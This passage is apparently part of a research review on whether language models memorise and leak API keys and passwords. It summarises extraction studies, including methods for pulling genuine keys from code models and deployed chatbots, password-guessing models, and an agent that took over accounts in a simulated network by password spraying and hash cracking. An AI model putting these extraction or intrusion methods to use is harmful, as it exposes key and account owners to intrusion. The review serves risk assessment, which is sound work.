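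Whether a model better retains secrets it saw early or late can depend on how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changes during training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate constant, codes that GPT-OSS-20B saw in the last fifth of fine-tuning reached the maximum median exposure, while codes from the first fifth reached 3.7 bits. When the rate shrank during training, as it does in many training runs, early codes reached 8.8 bits and late ones 1.3. By the time the model saw the late codes, the adjustments were too small to store them well.

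How well a model memorises a secret can also depend on the other secrets in its training data. In the same study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on data in which certain codes appeared only once. The median exposure of those codes was 4.1 bits when the data contained only rarely repeated codes, and 7.0 bits when the researchers added other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times. Nobody has shown that this effect carries over to pretraining. If it does, experiments with a few isolated canaries may underestimate how well a model retains rare keys, because pretraining corpora contain many keys, some copied thousands of times.

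It is less clear whether randomness makes a string easier or harder to memorise. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that models memorise complex sequences less often than simple ones when the training data contains few copies of them. This suggests that a model is less likely to memorise a key that leaked only once. The difference may shrink or disappear with more copies, and one study of code found that models memorised lists of data values more readily than program logic.

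### From early code models to larger ones

*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) was an early measurement of memorisation in code models. Its best-known finding is that CodeGen-Mono-16B, a 16-billion-parameter model trained mainly on code, reproduced 47 percent of the test samples.

The 47 percent is a share of passages already known to be extractable, not of the model's training data. The researchers took passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept only those that a smaller CodeGen model could already complete. They then drew 1,000 of these and tested each model with half as much context. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1 percent of its whole corpus.

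The comparisons between models and between kinds of text are more informative. The smallest model in the same CodeGen series reproduced 10 percent of the samples. The largest reproduced 69 percent of the 135 samples that were mainly data values and 44 percent of the 679 that were program logic. Secrets in code often appear among data values, and one memorised sample contained API keys, though Al-Kaswan and colleagues could easily find it with a search engine.

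Researchers have found much longer memorised passages in newer and larger models. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce nearly the whole book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the model's predictions are so concentrated on the original text that its output follows the book throughout.

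This shows how much a large model can store, but a famous book is poor evidence of whether a model will memorise a leaked key. People quote and copy the book all over the web, so it resembles a widely copied dummy key more than a password from a deleted page. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorisation still rises steadily with model size across several model families.

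*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages that Comma, an open model, had copied from its training corpus. Depending on the type of prompt, 14 to 20 percent of these passages began with a 50-token sequence that occurred only once in the corpus. Models can evidently reproduce some text that their training data does not repeat exactly. But Comma may have rebuilt some of these passages from similar text, which it cannot do with a random key.

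### What is not memorisation

A model that has seen many keys for a service learns their format and can invent convincing ones, but the format doesn't help it guess the random part of a genuine key. Even if the service had a billion live keys, a random 32-character string would match one of them only about once in 2 × 10⁴⁸ tries. So if a model outputs a genuine key of this kind, it must have memorised the key or found it in its context.

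A model's output can be partly recalled and partly invented. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) studied this with references to academic papers, using a paper's citation count to estimate how often it appeared in training. Below about 90 citations, the model mostly invented plausible details. Accuracy rose unevenly from there, and above about 1,250 citations the model reproduced references almost word for word. A partly correct reference may still lead a reader to the right paper, but a key does not work if even one character is wrong.

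Copying a key from a web page or file in the context is not memorisation either. Schwarzschild and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the input. They took the version of GPT-OSS-20B trained with the codes visible and replaced each code in the request with a new one. The model gave the new code every time, although each original had appeared 64 times in training.

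## What extraction studies have recovered from models

Extraction studies test condition 3, that a model can produce genuine keys without burying them in invented ones. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have prompted models for passwords and keys, checked which of the answers exist outside the model, and found genuine ones. But the groups gave the models very different amounts of help and accepted different evidence that a key was genuine, so a higher count in one study does not necessarily mean that its model leaks more.

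### Code-completion tools

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, originally ran on Codex (not the later coding agent of the same name), an OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code. In *CodexLeaks* (2023), Niu, Mirza and colleagues sent Codex 512 prompts designed to extract 19 kinds of personal information, from email addresses to private keys, and collected five answers to each. They could see the answers and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, but not its weights or training data.

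The researchers used GitHub as a stand-in for the training data. An automatic filter and a search of GitHub cut the 2,560 answers to 124. Two of the researchers read those and confirmed 43 leaks, about one for every 12 prompts.

Hardly any of these leaks would let someone into a system. Most were details such as email addresses and dates of birth. Only three were in the categories for passwords, tokens and private keys, and one of the passwords, which the researchers print partly masked, looks like a hash, the scrambled form in which a service stores a password. Typing a hash into the login page does not work. The researchers did not try to log in with anything they found. They attribute the low number of secrets to GitHub's secret scanning.

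In 30 of the 43 cases, the model output information about someone other than the person in the prompt, often someone mentioned in the same file. The three secrets were not among these 30 cases, but the pattern suggests that a model can retain a string without retaining its link to the person it belongs to.

Niu and colleagues also entered the 43 successful prompts into GitHub's search and found personal information in the top results for only nine. This is modest evidence for condition 6, since the model produced details that a quick search with the same words missed. The details leaked by all 43 prompts were on GitHub, however, because the researchers counted a leak only if they found a match there.

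Huang and colleagues (2024) focused on credentials. They masked the keys in public GitHub files and asked code-completion tools to fill the gaps, according to Zhao and colleagues. Nie and colleagues report that Copilot generated 2,702 credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer 129. These counts include any that the tools made up, and Nie and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that code models invent keys. The tools also had a strong hint, because each prompt came from a file that had contained a real key.

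### Open code models

Nie and colleagues worked with open models, so they could read the probability of every token. They collected 1,200 public code files, 200 for each of six types of key, and gave five models the code leading up to each key. The models produced 1,076 keys that count as real by the standard described earlier, which accepts a GitHub match in place of a working key. The totals ranged from 95 for StableCode-3B to 358 for CodeLlama-13B. Huang and colleagues' method recovered 230 such keys from the same models.

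The improvement came from a difference in how models predict genuine and invented keys. A model's probabilities are low for the first few tokens of a genuine key, then rise sharply once those tokens match a memorised sequence. For the 100 genuine Google keys examined, they were above 0.9 by the tenth token, while the probabilities for invented keys stayed scattered. Nie and colleagues trained a small scoring model to favour continuations that showed the genuine pattern. Without the scoring model, a standard search through the most likely continuations still found 845 real keys, so most of the memorised keys could be recovered without a special method.

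The total of 1,076 overstates the danger in several ways. It adds up the results for five models, so a key that two of them produced counts twice. Three of the six types (Google OAuth client IDs, Tencent Cloud secret IDs and Alibaba Cloud access key IDs) are not secrets on their own. They identify an application or an account, and a program normally needs a second string to get in. The models most often reproduced Stripe test keys, which developers use to try out payment code without moving real money. The researchers also do not report how many of the 1,076 a service accepted and how many were counted only because they were on GitHub.

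Nie and colleagues note that their check can also undercount memorised keys. If a key has expired and its owner has deleted it from GitHub, the check classes it as fake even if the model memorised it correctly. They therefore regard their count as a lower bound, especially for older models.

Rabin and colleagues could work from the actual training data instead of using GitHub as a stand-in, because the Allen Institute publishes the corpora behind its OLMo models. They masked email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys in code from those corpora and asked two OLMo models, each with 7 billion parameters, to restore them. At most 0.63 percent of the prompts led to a disclosure on a single try, and at most 2.41 percent led to at least one in ten tries. These rates cover all three kinds of data together and rest on a few dozen successes, too few to give a dependable rate for keys alone. The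 researchers also scored strictly, counting a failure when a model output a genuine item other than the masked one.

The researchers also gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, without trying to extract sensitive data. The models occasionally output an email address or phone number from the training data, but never a secret key. These tasks are closer to an agent's work than the masked-file tests are, because an agent would output a memorized key only if its task triggered recall of that key.

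In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of sensitive text a code model learns most easily. They took 9,000 Java files from The Stack v2, 1,500 for each of six kinds: keys, passwords, usernames, email addresses, personal names and IP addresses. They fine-tuned six open models on most of these files for ten passes. Then they gave each model code from the training files with the sensitive string and some neighbouring text removed, and counted a success if the output contained the missing string.

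In 1,200 attempts for each type of data, the models reproduced between 5 and 74 keys and between 8 and 90 passwords, a success rate below 8 percent at best. They reproduced up to 170 IP addresses and 155 usernames. For at least two-thirds of the keys, the model's average probability for the correct tokens stayed below 10 percent throughout training. About 13 percent of the keys were easy to learn and accounted for most of the key leaks. A likely reason is that the same key appeared in several files, though the researchers did not test this.

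Some of these results may reflect data the models had memorized before the experiment. Yang and colleagues chose The Stack v2 because developers use it to train code models, so fine-tuning may have strengthened existing memorization. They also estimate the causal effect of learning difficulty on leakage, but within each of two pairs of models, the published estimates are identical to the last digit. That looks like a copying error, so the counts of recovered strings are more reliable evidence.

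Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether passwords are hard to learn. In *PrivCode* (2025), researchers planted made-up personal details in fine-tuning data, and models memorised passwords, email addresses and IP addresses more readily than names and usernames. One model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, reproduced every kind of detail when the data contained ten copies. A later study, *PrivCode++* (2026), found leakage of up to 100% in several models when the data contained 100 copies. An unusual string may be hard to learn from a single file but easy to recognise after many repetitions, which would fit both sets of results.

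### Keys from deployed models

Companies that run chatbots usually train them to decline requests for private data, and they keep the weights private. Zhao and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2025) still extracted training data from production chatbots, using only the chatbots' output and prompts that pushed the models out of their trained behaviour. This shows that safety training can hide memorised text without removing it. Zhao and colleagues group the study with others on training data in general, which did not try to extract random keys in a fixed format.

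To extract keys, Zhao and colleagues train a second model on the first model's answers and then search the second model. They can search it as often as they like without sending more requests to the company that runs the first. They tested the method on models they had taught known keys, and then on three deployed systems.

The controlled test covered five providers: DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, OpenRouter (which passes requests on to many AI models) and the payment company Stripe. For each provider, the researchers paired 100 keys with 100 pieces of code that call its service, and fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the result. They then tested the models as an outsider would, seeing only their answers. Because the researchers knew all the keys, they could count exact matches without the uncertainty of a GitHub search.

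It is unclear where those keys came from. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that they collected 500 valid keys from the five platforms, and in another that they generated all the credentials themselves and kept them private. Both could be true if they created the keys through their own accounts, but they do not say so. If the keys came from public code, the model could already have been trained on them before the experiment began. It could have learned new, private keys only from the fine-tuning.

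For each model, the table gives the number of keys recovered out of 100 with the better of two versions of the method. The last column gives the real rate, which is the share of plausible-looking keys that were genuine. This rate is averaged over the three models for prompts that closely resembled the training code.

| Provider | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
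| Google | 62 | 56 | 65 | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 45 | 54 | 22–23% |
| OpenRouter | 45 | 41 | 51 | 8% |
| Stripe (test keys) | 5 | 20 | 60 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13 | 17 | 2% |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 49 | |

The researchers could recover most of the keys without the new method. When they took each model's most likely continuation, they recovered 28, 30 and 44 keys on average, so the method added five to seven per model. The models had learned many of the keys so well that anyone who prompted them with roughly the right code would have received them.

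Results varied widely around the averages. The extraction method recovered more than half of the Google keys from each of the three models, but no more than 17 of the OpenAI keys from any of them. Key length is probably part of the reason, since every additional token is another chance for a mistake. The method took roughly twice as long to generate candidates for OpenAI as for Google, which suggests that the OpenAI keys were longer. Length cannot explain why LLaMA-3-8B yielded 60 Stripe keys and DeepSeek-Coder-7B only five from the same kind of data.

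For the field test, the researchers gave one code prompt to three systems whose training they did not control. Alibaba's Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two DeepSeek keys. All six keys belong to the two providers whose keys were easiest to recover in the controlled test. Each key had a public match on GitHub, and the researchers did not test whether any still worked.

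This is the most direct evidence that widely used commercial models can output real leaked keys, since a model could not have guessed a long random one. But the GitHub matches have other possible explanations. A sample key from a tutorial would also appear on GitHub, and Zhao and colleagues do not describe a check for such examples like the one Nie and colleagues used. A coding assistant could also have written the same predictable dummy key for many users, some of whom then published it on GitHub. Neither explanation applies to a key that is random and private, but only the owner or the issuing service could confirm that the six keys were.

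It is also unclear whether every key came from the weights. Zhao and colleagues say the systems they tested included Claude Code, an agent that can use tools, and their account of the field test does not rule out that a system found a key by searching rather than recalling it.

The researchers also present the six keys only as representative examples and do not report how many candidates the three systems produced in all, so nobody can calculate what share of the field test's candidates were genuine. Six genuine keys among ten candidates would be alarming, but six among ten thousand would be of little use to an intruder who had to try them all.

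### How many of the keys are genuine

The real rate, the share r of candidate keys that are genuine, determines how many keys an intruder can expect to try. If the intruder tries them in random order, finding the first genuine key takes about 1/r attempts on average. In Zhao and colleagues' test, that is about four attempts for a Google key and about forty for an OpenAI key. Rates for individual combinations of model and provider varied more. The highest was 37 percent, or about three attempts, while the rate for Stripe keys from DeepSeek-Coder-7B was under 1 percent, or more than a hundred attempts. These figures are for finding any genuine key, and an intruder with a particular target would need more attempts because most of the genuine keys would give access to something else.

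Filtering out invented keys helps only a little. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added statistical tests to reject strings that looked too regular to be real keys. All 170 genuine keys passed, and the share of candidates that were genuine rose from 6.2 to 6.9 percent. These figures imply that the tests removed only about 250 of roughly 2,700 candidates. The other invented keys looked random enough to pass because models imitate the appearance of real keys well.

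Nie and colleagues do not report real rates, but their totals are enough to calculate them. Besides the six types in their main test, they tried their method on eight others, with 100 prompts for each.

| Model | Six main types: plausible | Genuine | Real rate | Eight other types: plausible | Genuine | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableCode-3B | 509 | 95 | 19% | 236 | 8 | 3% |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 615 | 199 | 32% | 232 | 5 | 2% |
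| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 467 | 214 | 46% | 209 | 17 | 8% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 698 | 358 | 51% | 253 | 50 | 20% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 395 | 210 | 53% | 209 | 1 | 0.5% |
| All five | 2,684 | 1,076 | 40% | 1,139 | 81 | 7% |

The 40 percent figure for the main types is far above any average Zhao and colleagues report, but the main types include test keys and identifiers that do not grant access on their own. The other eight types are a better guide to dangerous keys. They include Stripe keys for real payments, of which the models produced 47, and GitHub access tokens, of which the method produced none. For five of the eight types, the method produced hundreds of plausible keys but found no genuine one in any of the five models.

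The method recovered only 11 Amazon access key IDs, although these were the most common of the eight types on GitHub. Nie and colleagues suspect that the models had mainly memorised the dummy key in Amazon's documentation. In the main test, DeepSeek-Coder had also memorised a dummy key from Tencent so well that the scoring model mistook its tokens for those of a genuine key.

Larger models may be better at reproducing secrets. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compared Pythia models that differ only in size, checking the email addresses they produced against the training data. One model, about nine times larger than another, produced about 40 times as many real addresses, and a greater share of its addresses were real. However, email addresses are much easier to learn than random keys because they often contain names and familiar domains. Nie and colleagues' test of keys found no such steady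 improvement with size. StarCoder2-15B, the largest model they tested, had the highest real rate for the main key types and the lowest for the others.

### From a research test to an intrusion

The highest recovery rates come from models that had just been fine-tuned on a small set of keys, which favours retention. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is tiny next to a pretraining corpus and may not show how memorisation works at that scale. Recovery was lower under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues recovered 35 to 49 percent of the keys they had taught their models, and Rabin and colleagues got the masked item from OLMo on the first try for fewer than 1 percent of prompts. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

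Zhao and colleagues did no fine-tuning for their field test, and Nie and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they tested. Both studies show that a model can retain some genuine keys from its developer's own training, but not how common this is, because the researchers did not know how many keys the models had seen.

Researchers also supply context that an intruder would often lack. Nie et al., Rabin et al. and Yang et al. all took their prompts from files that contained the kind of secret they wanted, and an intruder who had such a file could read the secret directly. Yang et al. defend the approach by arguing that code surrounding secrets is always available in open repositories. That is true of code in general, but the code that surrounded a particular secret may not be available once the secret has disappeared.

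There is better evidence that exact context is unnecessary. Niu and colleagues got 34 of their 43 leaks from general templates written without looking up a particular file, and these worked slightly more often than prompts sampled from GitHub. But nearly all of the leaks were personal details rather than secrets. Zhao and colleagues argue that an outsider can start from the standard code that providers publish for calling their services. They imitated this by editing the code they had trained their models on. Heavy editing lowered the real rate from about 24 to 19 percent for Google keys and from 23 to 17 percent for DeepSeek keys, and made almost no difference for the other three providers. So a model can produce a key from code that only resembles the original. But even the most heavily edited prompts began as training code, while an intruder might have only a company's name.

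The researchers in these studies generated thousands of candidate keys, discarded the malformed ones and checked the rest against known answers or GitHub. An agent that recalls a key during a break-in usually writes only one candidate and has to decide whether to trust it. If it generated more, it would need a way to choose among them. None of these studies measured how often an agent's first answer is the right key for the system it is attacking.

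An agent could not use GitHub to check a key that has vanished from the web, so it would have to try each candidate on the service itself. Recall matters most for vanished keys, but the studies' methods are worst at detecting them. Niu and colleagues could confirm a leak only if it was still on GitHub, and Nie and colleagues would have recognised a vanished key only if the service still accepted it. Rabin and colleagues had the corpus, so they could have recognised a vanished key, but they did not check whether the keys in it were still online.

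## Passwords and breach dumps

A working password is weaker evidence of memorisation than a random key, because many people choose the same passwords. A model that has learned a few popular passwords from ordinary web text can guess a stranger's password without having memorised anything about that person.

Kaspersky's *World Password Day* (2026) describes patterns in 231 million different passwords leaked between 2023 and 2026. The great majority began or ended with a digit, and use of "Skibidi", a word from an internet craze, rose 36-fold in a couple of years. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites research finding that between 20 and 59 percent of users reuse an existing password unchanged on other services, and 21 to 33 percent alter it slightly. A password stolen from a defunct forum may therefore still open its owner's email, whereas an API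 key normally works only at the service that issued it.

### What a breach dump contains

Many dumps pair an email address or username with a password. Hunt's *Telegram Combolists and 361M Email Addresses* describes lists of such pairs, which people post on Telegram and attackers use for credential stuffing. Li and Wang cite one compilation of 26 billion credentials, more than three for every person alive, so it must contain many duplicates or many accounts per person.

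Services usually store passwords as hashes, so the passwords in a dump may be unreadable until someone cracks them by hashing likely passwords and looking for matches. Cracked passwords often circulate without the accounts they belonged to. The best-known list of passwords without accounts comes from a 2009 breach of RockYou, a social-media application maker that stored passwords in plain text. Security testers and researchers routinely use the list. A model trained on it could learn which passwords people choose, but not who chose them.

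A crawler would probably miss a file attached to a Telegram message, but it could pick up the same data from a public paste or a code repository. The published scans of training data do not measure how often this happens.

An intruder could use three kinds of information about passwords: which ones are common, which ones manufacturers set by default, and which one belongs to a particular account. Anyone can download lists of common and default passwords. Breach dumps in the training data would therefore give a model an advantage over those lists only if the model had memorized which passwords belong to which accounts.

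### Common passwords

Researchers have trained models to guess passwords. *PassGPT* (2023) introduced a model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained only on leaked passwords. The model guessed twice as many unseen passwords as earlier neural methods. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) started from the published GPT-2, already trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. They tested it on another 2.4 million and compared it with PassGPT and with Hashcat, a standard cracking program that applies hand-written rules to lists of words. The table shows the share of test passwords that each method guessed.

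| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Anand and colleagues credit PassGPT+'s improvement over PassGPT to what GPT-2 had learned about language. That is reasonable, since people build passwords from words and names, but PassGPT+ was also larger and trained for three passes through the passwords instead of one. The comparison does not separate the effects of these differences. On passwords from a 2020 leak that were not in RockYou, PassGPT+ kept 79 percent of its success rate without further training, so it had learned patterns that are not specific to one website.

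The researchers removed the training passwords from the test, so a correct guess came mostly from learning how people construct passwords, not from recalling a breach dump. GPT-2's web training text may have included some of the test passwords, since many are ordinary words. The rates also count each password once, however many people use it, so they do not show how many accounts an intruder could open.

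The number of guesses an attacker can make matters more. Someone who has stolen a file of hashes can make a hundred million guesses on their own computer, while a login page may lock the account after a handful. At 100,000 guesses, far more than most login pages would allow, the rule-based program was slightly ahead of both language models. *MAYA* (2025), a comparison of six password models on eight leaked datasets, found that extra guesses became less productive as the models used up the easy passwords.

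### General models as guessers

A general model is trained on text about people and organisations as well as passwords, so it might guess better when given information about its target. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) adapted open general models to password guessing and tested them on 11 real datasets. Given personal information about each user, the system guessed the passwords of 12.54 to 31.63 percent of ordinary users within 100 tries.

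These rates are high for so few guesses, but methods that predate language models already achieved much of this success. Zou and colleagues report an improvement of 15.10 to 45.98 percent over the best earlier method. This must be a relative gain, because the upper figure is larger than any of the success rates. Even with the largest gain, the earlier method would have achieved more than two-thirds of the new system's success rate.

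General models without such training did badly in the one direct test found. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, gave three models the names, birth dates, hobbies and other details of 20,000 invented people and asked for ten guesses at each person's password. The best model guessed 1.34 percent of the passwords when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation, and no model guessed any exactly. Traditional methods guessed 17 to 31 percent according to the paper's table, although its text reports 33 percent for a method listed in the table at 22 percent.

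The test is weak evidence about current chat models, because the largest of the three models tested had about 1.3 billion parameters and the passwords belonged to fictional users. Rehman and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they had no training on leaked passwords, which would be consistent with Zou and colleagues' results. But a much larger model might have learned enough about password habits from general text to succeed without that training.

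### Default passwords

A large model can very probably reproduce the default passwords of many products besides the router mentioned earlier, but anyone can look these passwords up. No published study appears to have measured how many default passwords models can reproduce, or how often they give the wrong one for a product.

Such a measurement would help defenders estimate how quickly an agent could get into a neglected device, but they would learn little from it about leaked secrets.

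### The password of a named account

No published study appears to have tested whether a general model reproduces account and password pairs from a known breach dump. This is the largest gap in the evidence on passwords, because training on such a dump would be worse than training on an ordinary word list only if the model retained the pairs.

In the closest experiment, *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) mixed the first 200 passwords of the RockYou list into customer-support messages and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT on them. They recovered 37 of the passwords. They had deliberately encouraged memorisation by training on the data 200 times, so the recovery rate does not apply to pretraining. The same short phrase introduced every password, and nothing linked a password to a particular customer's account. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would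 output common passwords, some of which could easily have been in OPT's pretraining data.

Testing whether a model has memorised account-password pairs is harder than testing for keys. If one user in a hundred has the same popular password, a model that gave this answer for every account would be right 1 percent of the time without having memorised any pairs. To demonstrate recall, researchers would have to show that the model does better with the true pairs than with the same passwords shuffled among the accounts. They would also have to work with stolen personal data, and they could not log in to strangers' accounts to see which passwords still worked.

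Earlier findings are mixed on whether a model would memorize username and password pairs from a breach dump. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can link an arbitrary four-digit code to the text around it within 16 repetitions, so a model can learn a pair it sees often enough. Criminals keep recombining old breaches into new lists, which could supply the repetitions if several of those lists reached the training corpus. But most pairs would compete with billions of similar lines. A password is also little use with the wrong username, and in 30 of the 43 leaks that Niu and colleagues confirmed in Codex, the details belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt. A model may well retain a few heavily copied pairs from pretraining, but it seems unlikely to retain a whole breach dump.

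### Passwords that models make up

Language models are also a new source of guessable passwords, because people and coding agents ask them to generate passwords. Unlike a proper password generator, which gives every character an equal chance, a language model favours likely continuations, so its passwords can look random while following a narrow pattern.

In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the AI security company Irregular asked each of several leading models for a password 50 times, always in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one appeared 18 times. Irregular used the distribution of characters at each position to estimate that the model's 16-character passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 bits for truly random ones. Using GPT-5.2's token probabilities, it estimated about 20 bits for a 20-character password from that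 model. A truly random one would have more than 120.

Measuring such passwords in bits of entropy can make them seem safer than they are. An attacker who had to search 2²⁷ equally likely passwords would need up to 134 million guesses. But if one password accounts for 18 answers in 50, as in the Claude test, a single guess has a 36 percent chance of success, and lockout rules don't block a first attempt. The 36 percent figure applies to one model and one simple request, and a real task may produce a different distribution.

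Coding agents can run a secure password generator with one command, but they do not always do so. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually made up the password itself. With Opus 4.6 it usually ran a proper generator, until the researchers changed one word of the request. Some agents also wrote invented passwords into database settings during larger tasks in which the user had not mentioned passwords. Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) had already described chat models putting common passwords directly into code for cloud systems.

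How weak model-written passwords appear depends on the attacker assumed. Kaspersky (2025), which sells a password manager, tested 1,000 passwords written by chat models and judged 88 percent of DeepSeek's, 87 percent of Llama's and 33 percent of ChatGPT's too weak to withstand a sophisticated attack. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) also found that models differ in how often they produce weak passwords. But Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways* reports an experiment in which PassBERT, a model that guesses passwords for particular people, inferred only 22 of 25,000 strong passwords generated by language models. This shows that the passwords did not resemble those PassBERT's targets would choose, but an attacker who knew the patterns in the generating model's passwords might still guess them.

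GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords* extended Irregular's test to 40 models and 8,000 passwords. Only 35 percent of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique. The GPT-5 family never repeated a whole password, but its passwords shared recognisable fragments. The researchers built a statistical classifier from these patterns and applied it to 34 million passwords published on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It attributed 28,000 of them, about one in 1,200, to language models.

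GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread. Its count is uncertain because the classifier identified the right model in only 55 percent of tests and the researchers set a strict threshold for including a password. The count also covers only published passwords. Passwords on private servers could be more or less common, and they matter more to an intruder, who could not find them in public sources.

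An agent that opened a database by trying the password its own model generates most often would be guessing. It would not need a leaked secret in its training data, so removing breach dumps from the corpus would not stop it. The distinction between guessing and recalling may become less clear over time, because later models can train on invented passwords that appear in public code, and the repeated ones are the easiest to memorise.

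### Published lists and tailored guesses

General models may add little to password guessing because existing tools are already good. Common and default passwords are public, and rule-based programs can expand a list into millions of variations with very little computation. Anand and colleagues found that language models did better only after more guesses than a login page would normally allow. An intruder with a model and a word list may therefore do no better on simple guessing than one with only the word list.

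An agent can tailor its guesses to an organisation by reading the company's website, working out how usernames are formed, noting which products are in use and picking a few passwords that fit. This could matter most where a login page allows only five or ten attempts, since a long list is then useless. Zou and colleagues' success rates show that a few guesses can succeed when they draw on information about the target, although the study used details about individuals and models adapted to the task.

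*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes a test in which an agent could have done this. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o issued the commands, in a simulated company network whose users were named after *Game of Thrones* characters. The agent took over at least one account in all six runs. It planned to try a few common default passwords, none of them linked to the organisation, on a few usernames at a time to avoid locking the accounts.

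The agent obtained one password by capturing its hash from the network and cracking it with the RockYou list, which was already on its machine. The model decided what to capture and which tool to use, but the password came from a file available to any human attacker. To show that an agent's own tailored guesses work better than a standard list, researchers would have to test both on the same accounts with the same small number of attempts. No such comparison appears to have been published for a leading general model.

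If tailored guessing turns out to work well, leaked secrets will explain only part of its success. Manuals, news stories and security advice describe how companies name accounts and how employees choose passwords, and a model can find details about a particular target through search. It could have all this information without having memorized any part of a breach dump.

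## Whether a leaked secret still works, and on what

Even a genuine key may be useless to an intruder. Its owner may have cancelled it, the intruder may not know which account it opens, or the account may hold nothing worth taking. Condition 4 covers these problems. The extraction studies provide little evidence on it because most did not test whether the keys they recovered still worked. Better evidence comes from people who find leaked secrets in public places, test them, and retest them later.

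### Which account a secret opens

Many API keys identify the account they belong to. When a shop's website sends a key to Mailchimp, the mailing-list service, Mailchimp can tell from the key which account's list to use. An agent that recalled the key would only have to know that it was for Mailchimp to copy the list or write to the shop's customers in the shop's name. But the agent could not choose which shop's key it recalled, so an intruder targeting one company would need the model to have retained a key belonging to that company.

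A cloud administrator key is harder for a model to recall because it often comes in two parts, and the model would have to retain both and match them correctly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues an identifier and a secret, and a program needs both. The 11 AWS identifiers that Nie and colleagues recovered from code models would therefore not give access on their own. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* describes a scanner that raises an alert for paired credentials only if it finds both parts in the same file.

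Passwords and private keys usually need even more context. A database password, for example, does not reveal the database's address. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), researchers left decoy files in cloud storage and watched how visitors used them. In eight cases, someone followed a file's login instructions exactly and tried to get into the server. Those visitors had the whole file, whereas an agent relying on a model that had retained the password but not the server's address would have to guess where to use it. Models do lose such links, as Codex did with personal details.

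### What the secret permits

A key's permissions can change after it leaks. Google's public Maps keys originally did little more than identify the project to bill. Leon showed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that many had since become sensitive. If anyone at a company enabled Gemini for a project, that project's existing unrestricted keys could also access Gemini and any files the company had uploaded there. Google did not warn the owners. Leon found 2,863 live keys with this access in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl. One of Google's own had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, so a model could have memorised it while it was still harmless.

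Other leaked keys give broad access from the start. The 119 working GitHub keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites gave access to 9,720 repositories, with administrator rights over 7,942 of them. Access varied widely, from one key that reached 3,496 repositories to some that reached none. They also found an AWS key with root access, meaning full control, to several services of a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system.

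Owners sometimes misjudge the danger of a leaked key. One company told Demir and colleagues that its exposed key could only add data to a single stream, so a thief could do no worse than submit junk or run up costs. Several others had called their keys harmless without knowing that the keys had much broader permissions.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* gives the largest count of cloud administrator keys. In August 2026 the company retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found 768 working ones that gave full control of a business's account. These made up 94 percent of the working keys it could link to a business. That share is misleading because the company linked keys to businesses largely through contact details that only powerful keys can read, so it would have missed many weaker business keys.

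Most of the accounts behind the keys seem nearly idle. Among the accounts whose July 2026 spending Truffle Security could read, the median was three cents, and the company describes the typical key as opening an abandoned experiment. Fifty accounts had spent more than $1,000. GitGuardian, by contrast, rates only about 10 percent of valid secrets as inherently low-impact, but it analyzed its business customers' systems, where a key is more likely to protect something valuable. The public leaks Truffle Security studied are closer to what a model would learn from. Hugging Face datasets were the largest single source of the AWS keys in that study and had the highest share of root keys, at 17.9 percent.

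### How long leaked secrets keep working

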